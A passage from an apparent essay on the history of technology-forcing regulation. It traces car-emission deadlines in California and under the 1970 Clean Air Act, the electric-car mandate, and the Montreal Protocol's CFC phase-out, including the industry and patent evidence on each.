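In January 1965, Los Angeles County asked the federal government to investigate the carmakers for conspiracy. A grand jury began work in 1966, and in January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four carmakers, their association and several truck and vehicle makers under the Sherman Antitrust Act. It alleged that the defendants had agreed not to compete in developing or installing pollution controls, had delayed the crankcase valve, and had conspired to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before 1967. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the government also claimed the industry met the 1966 date only because outside companies had developed similar devices.

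The parties settled that autumn. The settlement ended the cross-licensing agreement and prohibited the companies from exchanging confidential emission technology, but did not require them to admit wrongdoing. It also barred them from presenting a united front to regulators on emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). California's attorney general and officials from cities around the country objected, but the judge approved the settlement and sealed the grand jury's records, which kept the evidence from other litigants. In private suits against the carmakers, the plaintiffs conceded that neither proof of any specific delay nor proof of a conspiracy to obstruct outside device makers was at issue, according to the ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

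Neither the settlement nor that ruling established how much delay the agreement had caused. The internal memoranda are strong evidence that the carmakers meant to hold off until 1967, but they managed to do so only until 1966. The more damaging delay may have come before 1964, when Ford and General Motors were developing systems but had no reason to submit them.

### How the controls performed

In November 1966 Los Angeles County's air pollution agency reported on the board's tests of 532 cars from the 1966 model year. More than half exceeded at least one of the two limits, and the agency predicted that practically all would fail by 50,000 miles. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, another ingredient of smog, which the state did not yet limit, had risen greatly. Some ways of burning fuel more completely produce more of them. Hahn complained that motorists had paid "$47 million for potential junk".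 The board's director answered that the average car came close to the standards and that nitrogen oxides had risen about 10%.

The controls still helped. Cooke cites a 1969 study which found that they cut emissions by about 60% over a car's life compared with a car that had none. But carmakers had reason to focus on passing the test rather than keeping the air clean. Midway through the 1967 model year, American Motors and others began replacing air injection with Chrysler's simpler package, which they could copy free under the 1955 agreement. Chrysler's own engineers had found that the package needed more frequent and stricter tune-ups to keep emissions down, and California did not require drivers to get tune-ups.

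### The same rule for used cars

The trigger worked much less well for used cars. In June 1964 the board had approved only the afterburner for them, and only for 1962 and later models. The legislature then capped the installed price of used-car devices at $65. At a hearing in March 1966 Louis Fuller, the head of Los Angeles County's pollution agency, told legislators that the afterburner had cost about $85 to $90, so the cap had ruled it out. Norris Thermador had a device that could sell for $65, but it was reluctant to spend millions of dollars on production. As Fuller understood it, the company worried that the law might change and that the duty would not start until the board had approved a second device. Its sales therefore depended on the board also approving a competitor's device under the same price cap.

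Fuller thought that even a device perfected that year would take about three more years to reach drivers, and that by then the scrapping of old cars would have achieved nearly the same reduction.

California tried again in 1968 with a law that made retrofits compulsory once the state's new Air Resources Board had certified devices. Austin and colleagues describe the outcome in *Vehicle Emission Control*. The programme for cars built between 1955 and 1965 began in September 1972, when the newest were about seven years old. A second programme, to cut nitrogen oxides from 1966 to 1970 models, followed in April 1973. Owners had to fit a device when a car changed hands. Devices in the first programme cut hydrocarbons by 42% on average. Those in the second cut nitrogen oxides by 24%, well short of the 42% required for certification. The state ended the first programme in 1980.

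Most of the certified devices worked by disconnecting part of the ignition timing system, and one cost about $10. Given how simple they were, California had probably been waiting since 1960 for a supplier confident of finding customers rather than for a new invention.

### Why the trigger fired, and what the wait cost

The new-car trigger was met because the act counted devices from firms that would never bear the duty. If it had counted only carmakers' devices, the carmakers could have kept or moved the 1967 target themselves. Because the limits were numerical, the carmakers could hardly deny that compliance was possible once a device had passed at 275 parts per million and 1.5%, and the association's secretary planned to argue about engineering time instead. The one-year deadline left little room for that argument. The companies had to buy the suppliers' devices or finish their own, and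 they chose in eight weeks.

But for four years after the governor signed the act, California had no exhaust requirement scheduled, and the first controlled cars left the factories more than five years after the signing. A fixed deadline could probably have come sooner. Chrysler believed in March 1962 that it could meet the limits, and the other carmakers could have copied its package under their agreement. Legislators in 1960 could not have known this, and a fixed date might have run into the objection that the county's lawyer raised in 1953. An earlier date might also have produced the same cheap controls with the same faults. Even so, each year of waiting put more new cars without exhaust controls on the roads. In 1967 the state health department expected hydrocarbon emissions in Los Angeles to return only to their 1957 level by 1970, although the state had aimed for the 1940 level. Growth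 in the number of cars accounts for part of the shortfall.

The suppliers' experience also made the method harder to repeat. They spent years developing and testing devices and triggered a requirement that benefited the whole state, but sold nothing to the carmakers. Norris Thermador, a member of one of the four partnerships, had good reason to want assurances before investing again. A legislature that wants outsiders to meet its trigger may have to promise them something in return, such as a purchase order or a share of what the regulated firms save by copying their work.

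## Dated car emission limits: the 1970 Clean Air Act and California's electric-car mandate

From 1965, federal law tied car emission limits to what existing technology could achieve. John Gardner, the health secretary, told senators in 1967 that the technology had tended to "meander along" until some regulation gave it a pull. The Clean Air Act amendments that became law on 31 December 1970 replaced this approach with a technology-forcing standard, a requirement beyond what existing technology can meet, so that firms have to develop the missing technology. Senator Edmund Muskie, the amendments' main sponsor, argued that Congress should ask what public health required, even if that meant asking industry for what seemed impossible at the time (Miller and Solomon 2009, *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*).

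### A date with one way out

Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the law allowed for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxide emissions had to fall 90% by the 1976 model year. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned these cuts into grams-per-mile limits that a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

Congress also included a suspension clause. From January 1972 a carmaker could ask for one extra year, and the head of the EPA had to hold a public hearing and answer within 60 days. The clause came before a federal appeals court in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), which set out its terms. The EPA could grant the year only if it found that:

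- the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the carmakers had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

This reversed the burden of proof in California's 1960 law, because the duty would now start unless the carmakers proved that nothing worked.

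### The refusal of 1972

Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within weeks. The EPA gathered results from 500 test cars, 384 run by vehicle makers and 116 by makers of catalysts and similar equipment. Only one car had met both limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. Even so, EPA head William Ruckelshaus refused all five applications on 12 May.

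The EPA's administrator reasoned that the carmakers had not proved the technology unavailable, because his staff could predict that it would work. The staff estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For Ford's cars the factors averaged 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles using the EPA's factor and 0.75 grams using the Academy's. The limit was 0.41. General Motors had not tested the type of converter that the EPA thought best, so the staff took readings from its cars without converters and estimated the effect of adding one, mostly from Ford's tests.

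### What the court feared

The four American applicants sued, and in February 1973 the court told Ruckelshaus to reconsider. The court held that the EPA could count on improvements during the roughly two years before production, rejecting General Motors' argument that "available" meant available at the time of the application. It also held that carmakers did not have to be able to keep offering every model, as long as they could meet the basic demand for new cars. But an agency that relied on a prediction had to show that its method was reliable, and the judges found several of the EPA's assumptions doubtful.

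The court also compared the harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary delay would do little harm, because the 1974 limits already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. Wrongly refusing a delay could eliminate a great many jobs. In theory the EPA could then shut down the industry, but the judges wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

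George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had thought it safer to refuse a suspension, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody could comply but probably couldn't withdraw a suspension once companies had relied on it. The court replied that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had invested most. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed to qualify in 1974, the government would probably lower the standard to a level General Motors could reach, and Ford would be left selling cars that cost more and drove worse than its rival's.

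The earlier worked example left out this cost by assuming that a firm that did the research and then complied was safe. If the government relaxes the rule at the last minute, that firm has paid for both the research and the compliance, while its unprepared rival has paid for neither. A developer that expects this has a reason not to get far ahead of its competitors. Deciding on the delay early, before companies had committed to production tools, protected the leader. To limit the damage to the deadline, the court stressed that its ruling did not support delay beyond 1976.

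### California first

Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings in March. His new decision, dated 11 April 1973, appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). In the eleven months since his refusal, six General Motors test cars had completed 50,000 miles; three met the 1975 limits at the end, and two more nearly did. He judged that models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass.

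Ruckelshaus granted the extra year mainly because the industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and nobody had made or handled them on that scale. To be ready, carmakers had ordered plants and tools while engineers were still designing the part, and had dropped their usual practice of trying a new technology on a few models first. Ruckelshaus had an interest in showing that his refusal had worked, but the companies had made these expensive commitments while they were suing over the date.

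He paired the delay with interim limits that were stricter in California than in the rest of the country. He expected the California limits to require a catalyst on every car sold there, about a tenth of the national total. Most models sold elsewhere could meet the looser limits without one. The interim limits still cut 1974 emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by about half.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
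|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled car | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 models, before the suspension | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1975 models, after it, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 models, after it, in California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 models, after the 1977 amendments | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994 models | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

### The date moves to 1981

In July 1973 the EPA also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year. In 1974 Congress moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to the 1977 model year and allowed another one-year suspension. Russell Train, Ruckelshaus's successor, granted it in early 1975 because of fears that converters gave off dangerous amounts of sulphuric acid. According to Dexter's 1979 report for the US Department of Transportation, *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, the danger never materialised.

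Carmakers wanted a five-year freeze on emission limits. A *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975) calculated that this would delay the original deadlines by seven years. President Ford had proposed a similar freeze in January 1975 in return for a promise of better fuel economy, and that June he asked Congress to extend the current limits to 1981, as the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975) records. Congress did not act that year.

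In August 1977, Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, five and six years after their original dates. Dexter lists the final carbon monoxide limit as taking effect in 1982. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams and set it for 1981. The 0.4-gram limit did not apply nationwide until the 1994 models, eighteen years after its original date.

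The deadlines set in 1970 held only approximately. But each time the government postponed one, it set a new date and enforced a limit stricter than the 1974 one in the meantime, so a carmaker that did nothing more to cut emissions after 1973 could not have sold its cars in 1975.

### The converter and who built it

Most 1975 models could have met the national interim limits through engine changes, as Ruckelshaus had predicted. Yet General Motors put oxidation converters, which burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, on all or nearly all of its 1975 cars. Chrysler fitted them to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to about a third. Engineers had been detuning engines to reduce pollution, and converters let them tune for fuel economy again, which mattered a great deal after the 1973 oil crisis.

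General Motors had earlier said that putting converters on its 1975 models was out of the question, according to the Science article. Once it had developed them, it told Congress that they were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. Ford and Chrysler were then asking Congress to freeze the 1974 limits, and Dexter counts General Motors' testimony among the main obstacles to that request. One observer put the company's spending on converters at about $215 million, and the need to recover that money gave the largest regulated firm a reason to defend the rule. Honda also weakened the case for a freeze, because the EPA had certified that its new engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter.

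The outside suppliers, whose approved devices no carmaker had bought in the 1960s, now got customers. Universal Oil Products, a partner in one of the devices California approved in 1964, became Chrysler's only catalyst supplier. Engelhard, a precious-metals company, supplied Ford, General Motors and six foreign makers. Carmakers could meet California's 1966 limits by adjusting their engines, but the 1970 Act's much stricter limits pushed them towards equipment they did not make.

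Nitrogen oxides were harder to control because they form at the high temperatures at which fuel burns cleanly. A three-way converter removes all three pollutants, but only if the engine mixes air and fuel at a ratio very close to 14.5 to 1. Keeping to that ratio requires an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that continually adjusts the mixture. Universal Oil Products had proposed a three-way device in 1973, but in early 1975 a General Motors vice-president still called it "a theoretical possibility".

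Volvo, Saab, Engelhard and the German parts maker Bosch built a working emission-control system together. The two carmakers were losing American sales because of rising Swedish labour costs and a stronger krona, and hoped that better technology would win them back. In June 1976 California's Air Resources Board announced that Volvo test cars had averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear. The cars emitted less than all the original limits allowed and used less fuel than Volvo's dirtier models.

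Industry engineers objected that California's test was easier than the federal one, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles and that the system might not suit larger engines. But the announcement came while Congress was debating whether to delay the limits until 1985 and perhaps drop nitrogen oxide control. The 1977 schedule fell between what the board proposed and what the industry wanted. General Motors planned to put three-way converters on all its American cars from the 1981 model year. Dexter concludes that non-automotive firms developed the core technology, and that without foreign carmakers in the American market Congress might well have weakened the limits.

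### Hearings that made companies talk

The suspension clause also produced information that nobody else had. The antitrust settlement of 1969 had barred carmakers from sharing their emission research. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, a paper on the hearings of 1972 to 1975, Vinsel describes the result as an "information vacuum" in which no one knew how far the technology had advanced, and argues that the EPA filled it through its technical assessments and hearings.

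A company that wanted a year's delay had to hand over its test results, and the EPA could subpoena companies that had not applied, so the agency could compare their accounts. Chrysler reported that up to 40% of catalysts had failed in its tests. EPA staff found that companies were counting any physical damage as a failure. When the staff compared five melted or cracked Ford catalysts with fourteen intact ones, they found no significant difference in how well the catalysts worked. Chrysler's tests put parts under far more stress than ordinary driving, and the company conceded in its submission that a car with a failed catalyst sometimes ran better.

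The EPA also heard from catalyst makers, who wanted to keep the deadline. Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst containers, predicted serious trouble, W. R. Grace gave a milder warning, and none of the other four suppliers contradicted the carmakers. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might otherwise have discounted the carmakers' warnings about production. He gave the suppliers' evidence more weight because delay would cost them money.

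Applicants still had an incentive to look unready, and they chose which tests to run. In 1972 Ruckelshaus complained that companies had often failed to describe the test car, repeat odd results or explain breakdowns. Suppliers may also have had reason to keep quiet. Engelhard told the EPA that Chrysler had replaced it with Universal Oil Products as punishment for publicly contradicting the carmaker about what catalysts could do. Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons. Even so, a carmaker that hid its progress could not keep the duty from starting if a rival or supplier showed that compliance was possible.

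### Evidence from patents

Gerard and Lave compare catalytic converters, which the EPA forced carmakers to adopt within a few years, with airbags, which did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They attribute the difference to the regulatory process rather than to cost or complexity.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, studied the effect of the emission rules on invention. They collected 2,098 American emission-control patents that domestic and foreign carmakers and suppliers applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured the rules' strictness by official estimates of the cost of emission equipment per car, either from the year before or averaged over the previous three years. They tested whether patenting rose with that cost in each of seven periods, controlling for the total number of car patents.

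The effect was clear in two periods, 1970–73 and 1990–93, after the two laws that set limits existing technology could not meet. The estimate was much larger for the first period (a coefficient of about 0.06) than for the second (0.003). The pattern held for both suppliers, which averaged 37 patents a year, and carmakers, which averaged 31. Patenting began to fall in the mid-1970s and stayed below 50 patents a year for most of the 1980s. The estimate for 1978–81 was slightly negative, which the researchers think the 1977 postponement may explain. The six leading American patent holders outpaced foreign firms only in the early 1970s.

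This is reasonable evidence that strict limits with deadlines stimulate invention, and weaker evidence that postponing them discourages it. The decline began before 1977, and the industry may have found the three-way converter by then. Patents vary widely in value, and equipment costs leave out much of the work of fitting new parts into a car. The 1969 settlement also makes the early peak harder to interpret. It ended carmakers' free use of each other's emission technology, which gave each more reason to patent its own just as the 1970 limits arrived. The count of all car patents wouldn't correct for this, because the settlement affected only emission control.

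Patent counts can also miss long-term effects. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, argues that carmakers began cutting emissions reluctantly, but engineers in the 1980s and 1990s came to see cleaner combustion as an interesting problem in its own right. Their work did much to put computers into cars, which nobody had expected in 1970.

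### The zero-emission mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board adopted a new programme of dated emission limits for cars. Most were limits in grams per mile that became stricter over time, but one part required the largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery-electric cars. These had to make up 2% of the carmakers' California sales in 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. The board planned to review progress every two years.

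The percentages never took effect as written. In 1996, after a review found that batteries would not be ready, the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% for 2003. It later let carmakers meet part of the 10% with very clean petrol cars and hybrids. Carmakers sued, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, and the board rewrote it in 2003.

Specialists disagree about what the mandate achieved. Hart describes a decade of lobbying and litigation with little development of new vehicles. Miller and Solomon answer that it produced rapid advances in electric-car technology and helped bring hybrids to market sooner. Both could be partly right, since batteries and motors improved even though carmakers sold few electric cars. But Toyota launched its first hybrid in Japan in 1997, where the mandate did not apply, so it is hard to say how much credit California deserves.

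The board set dated targets again in 2022, requiring zero-emission models to make up 35% of 2026 sales and all sales by 2035, though some plug-in hybrids could count. California needs a federal waiver to enforce its own car rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution cancelling the waiver for these percentages, so the 2026 requirement lost its legal force before most of that year's models went on sale. California sued to restore the waiver.

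### Why one date held better

Gerard and Lave's argument about who can grant delay seems at first to fit the contrast between the two programs. The EPA could give carmakers only one extra year, and any longer delay needed an act of Congress. California's board could rewrite its own mandate and reviewed it regularly, so carmakers knew when to make their case.

The ordinary exhaust limits that the same board set in the same 1990 programme fared much better than the electric-car mandate. American carmakers had called the programme's "ultra-low-emission" class unrealistically expensive. In January 1995 Honda announced that it could meet that limit with a petrol engine at reasonable cost. A Ford spokesperson then said that probably all manufacturers had some vehicles that met it, and that Ford just chose not to announce such things early. Carmakers had reversed themselves in much the same way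 in 1964. The board had the same power to back down on both parts of the programme, so the difference probably lay mostly in what each part required.

In 1970 engineers had a promising way to meet the limits. Catalysts already cleaned the exhaust of mining machinery, the carmakers' own researchers had found in 1957 that they were the best prospect for reducing hydrocarbons, and Honda soon showed that a different engine could meet the limits too. In 1990 batteries were the only practical way to power a car with no exhaust, and nobody could make a battery car good and cheap enough for ordinary drivers. Carmakers also needed customers to choose the electric model over a petrol car on the same forecourt. In 1975 buyers who disliked catalytic converters had much less choice, because most new cars had one.

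The 1970 limits were also easier to relax partially than California's electric-car mandate. When the EPA doubted that the industry could produce enough converters to reach 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, it could require 1.5 grams in most of the country and 0.9 in California, and still make every carmaker cut emissions in 1975. California's board could have asked for fewer electric cars in 1998, but each one still had to be fully electric, so a carmaker halfway to a usable battery had nothing to sell. In 1996 the board set the requirement at zero for five years.

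## The Montreal Protocol: fixed dates with scheduled technical reviews

Like the exhaust limits of 1970, limits on a chemical can tighten in steps, with a country cutting its use by a fifth, then by half, and then entirely. Governments took this approach to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for cutting CFCs and required regular expert reviews. Within five years, the member countries, or parties, had replaced a planned 50% cut with a ban.

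### Dates that held unless countries voted them down

The original text appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). From mid-1989 each country had to keep its CFC consumption at or below the 1986 level. The limit then fell to 80% of that level in July 1993 and 50% in July 1998. For halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, the protocol required only a freeze, starting in 1992.

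The parties could cancel the 50% cut only by a two-thirds vote of countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore block a cancellation. A negotiating draft in the archive of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, would have let countries with half of consumption cancel the cut, so the final wording made it harder to cancel.

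Tightening the schedule for chemicals already in the treaty was easier than adding new ones. If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds vote was enough, as long as the countries in favor accounted for at least half of consumption. This decision, called an adjustment, bound every party six months after official notice, without ratification. Adding a chemical required a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

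Beginning in 1990, the parties had to reassess the controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels prepared each assessment. The panels could influence the parties' votes, but the cuts did not require their approval. If a panel reported late, or found no substitute for some use of CFCs, the next cut still took effect on its date. Under a readiness trigger, either event would have postponed the cut.

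Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years.

### How a 50% cut became a ban

The parties rewrote the schedule at their June 1990 meeting in London. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists the new dates, which ended with a complete phase-out in 2000. The parties also agreed to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. At that review, in Copenhagen, they moved the phase-out to 1996, the date in the consolidated text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

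| Highest CFC consumption allowed, as a share of the 1986 level | Start date set in 1987 | Start date set in 1990 | Start date set in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | July 1993 | Step dropped | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | 1995 | Step dropped |
| 25% | – | – | 1994 |
| 15% | – | 1997 | Step dropped |
| Zero | – | 2000 | 1996 |

The original treaty would have required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption from July 1998, but their ban on new CFCs took effect in January 1996. The freeze on halons became a ban in 1994. The parties also added other chemicals to the treaty, including two solvents that industrialised countries had to give up in 1996.

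The acceleration did not apply to developing countries. Their ten-year delay ran from the dates set in 1990, so their phase-out was due in 2010 rather than 2006, and chemical companies elsewhere could keep making limited amounts of CFCs for them until then.

The reviews that led the parties to move the dates drew on evidence of danger as well as evidence of readiness. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. Nobody can say how far the dates would have moved on readiness alone, but it seems unlikely that governments would have banned CFCs by 1996 if industry had made no progress on replacing them.

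### Exemptions, one use at a time

Banning a chemical for all uses on one date would have caused trouble where no replacement existed. For halons, the 1990 adjustments let the parties permit essential uses for which "no adequate alternatives are available". The 1992 adjustments gave CFCs a similar exemption, which the parties used to keep asthma inhalers on sale while drug companies reformulated them. The ban applied to any use the parties did not exempt.

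Methyl bromide, a fumigant that kills pests in soil and stored crops, received the best-known exemptions. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997) limited industrialised countries to 75% of their 1991 levels and then, from 2001, to 50%. They had to stop altogether in 2005, except for uses the parties accepted as critical. To obtain an exemption, a government had to show that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, that losing the fumigant would significantly disrupt the market, and that research into alternatives was under way.

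For each exempt crop, the ban in effect waited for readiness, and as usual with such conditions, the growers had little reason to hurry the search for alternatives. California strawberry growers still had an exemption in 2016, eleven years after the deadline. But the delay covered only the crops that qualified, and it ended unless a government applied again and the parties agreed. All other growers had to stop using the fumigant in 2005, and the parties could use the experience of those who managed without it to check the claims of growers who said they could not.

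### DuPont stops its research and starts again

DuPont was the world's largest CFC maker, with about half of the US market and 27% of the world's in 1985. Its spending on substitutes rose and fell with the threat of regulation. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, puts it at $3 million to $4 million a year in the 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and the EPA proposed restricting other uses in 1980. The threat then faded as industry blocked the proposal, the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation, and scientists lowered their estimates of the damage to ozone.

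Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, gave a different reason. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes him as saying that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". The two explanations are closely related, because customers would buy a more expensive chemical only if a government took away the cheaper one.

In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFCs. According to its statement, it had identified several workable alternatives by 1980, but neither the market nor regulation had given it reason to commercialise them. With the right incentives, it expected to introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years, the time it needed to test for toxicity, build factories and change the equipment that used the chemicals.

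DuPont's delay in developing substitutes is probably the clearest evidence in the ozone case against waiting for readiness. The company already knew which molecules to try, but it would not begin the five years of work until it expected a rule. A law that took effect only once substitutes were on sale would have given it no reason to begin.

The common account that DuPont stopped its research around 1980 and resumed it in 1986 is fairly accurate. Smith records that DuPont spent $5 million on substitutes after the discovery of the ozone hole and before the treaty existed. But until 1988 the division's research spending, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average, and DuPont made its large investments only after governments had signed the treaty. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in alternatives.

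Maxwell and Briscoe explain why DuPont changed sides. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face fewer competitors. By 1986 its officials thought strict American regulation was coming anyway. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. A treaty would bind those European rivals too. DuPont still wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was pushing for ten.

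DuPont supported a gradual transition until early 1988, when it told senators that severe cutbacks would be unwarranted. Weeks later, after the March findings on northern ozone, it called for a total phase-out because the treaty's 50% cut was too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. That September, it announced a Texas factory that would begin making HFC-134a in 1990 as a substitute for the CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners.

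The ratchet effect gives firms a reason to hide their progress, but DuPont advertised its progress, and in 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the American timetable. A stricter rule would force DuPont's customers to switch to a product that DuPont was ready to sell.

DuPont reversed its argument when a rule threatened its new products. Environmental groups wanted to ban many HCFCs, CFC substitutes that still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. DuPont officials replied that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in HCFCs. Congress restricted them anyway in 1990.

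### What the patents show

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) was the first statistical test of whether the treaty caused innovation. Dugoua used a program to search the text of American patents and scientific articles for every name chemists use for 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The number of each per year was low and flat until 1987, then climbed steeply.

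Research in general might have been growing at the time, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. The study used hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that appear in similar kinds of patents but have nothing to do with ozone. The first method, difference-in-differences, compared the change in patents and articles for the 14 substitutes after 1987 with the change for 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to theirs. It also adjusted for the subjects the patents and articles discussed. Because American law began to regulate the pollutants in 1990, the comparison stopped at 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles.

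The second method, synthetic control, treated the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compared them with a weighted mix of pollutants whose patent counts had matched theirs up to 1985. Dugoua then ran the same test on each pollutant as if the treaty had covered it, to see how often a jump in patents as large as the substitutes' would appear by chance. The substitutes' jump was larger than almost all the others.

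| Method | Extra patents a year | Rise in patents | Extra articles a year | Rise in articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 21 per molecule | Almost 400% | 13 per molecule | 576% |
| Synthetic control | 84 for the whole group | 135% | 49 for the whole group | 177% |

The abstract of an earlier version, Dugoua (2021), gave figures of 400% and 500%, which people still quote. The manuscript dated three days before the journal accepted it repeats them in its introduction, although its main estimate for articles works out at 576%. The abstract of the published article (Dugoua 2025, *Review of Economics and Statistics*) gives no percentages.

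The lower estimates are safer to quote. The first method counts a patent once for every substitute it names, so 3,270 patents became 5,999 observations, while the second counts each patent once. Repeat counting less than doubles the total, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the methods. Even on the lower estimate, patenting more than doubled.

A patent that merely mentions a molecule is weak evidence of useful work on it, so Dugoua gave more weight to documents that named a substitute often or that later researchers cited often, and still found the rise. Companies filed about 96% of the patents. Of the 566 companies that filed after 1987, 87% had never patented anything on these substitutes before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents. The prospect of a ban had drawn in outsiders as well as the firms that made CFCs.

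It is harder to say which part of the agreement caused the rise. The estimates cover everything from the signing in 1987 to the tighter dates of 1990 and 1992 and the national laws that followed, so they cannot separate the effect of the dates from the effects of the reviews or the trade rules. Dugoua compares what happened with a world in which individual countries took limited action, but the EPA was already pressing for American rules, and some of the research might have happened without a treaty.

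The ozone hole is another possible cause, since it alarmed the public in the same years. To test for consumer pressure, Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes with only industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply after 1987, so consumer pressure is an unlikely explanation. The hole may still have raised companies' expectations of regulation, which this test would not detect.

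### Were the substitutes already there?

Some writers think the treaty succeeded because it required little. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Dugoua quotes, argued that American manufacturers were already moving to safe alternatives and that an agreement was largely in their interest. This fits economic theory, in which countries tend to sign environmental agreements when complying is cheap. European producers suspected at the time that DuPont backed limits because it had made a secret breakthrough.

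If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them before competitors did once the treaty created a market. Dugoua counted monthly patent applications and found a gradual rise, with no sudden peak after September 1987, when the treaty was signed. Most of the patents granted to DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, date from 1989 or later. But in the weeks after the signing, both applied for patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start.

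The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they use "available" in different senses. Chemists had known the substitute molecules for decades, and some patents on them date from the 1930s. DuPont already made one, HCFC-22, in large quantities. But for most uses nobody had shown that a substitute was safe, affordable or compatible with existing machines. In March 1988 DuPont and Allied expected safety tests on the leading refrigerant and foam substitutes to take at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had recently tested a promising solvent for cleaning electronics and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals.

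The first cuts were also easier than the last. Companies could cut CFC use substantially by recycling, plugging leaks and switching to known chemicals in products like fast-food packaging. Only a full phase-out required new refrigerants. Dugoua concludes that the 1987 negotiators chose targets that industry expected to meet if it did the research, and that this research then made stricter targets affordable. A first step that looked feasible probably also made the dates more believable, whereas carmakers could plausibly call the first step of California's electric-car mandate impossible.

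Some customers replaced CFCs without waiting for the chemical companies. DuPont had planned to sell the electronics industry a replacement for the solvent CFC-113, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Manufacturers switched instead to water-based cleaning, or to ways of making circuit boards that needed no cleaning. "The writing was on the wall," an environmental manager at one manufacturer told Maxwell and Briscoe. An official who had asked the CFC makers whether a substitute was ready would have missed these alternatives, because the CFC makers did not produce them.

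### What made the ozone case easier

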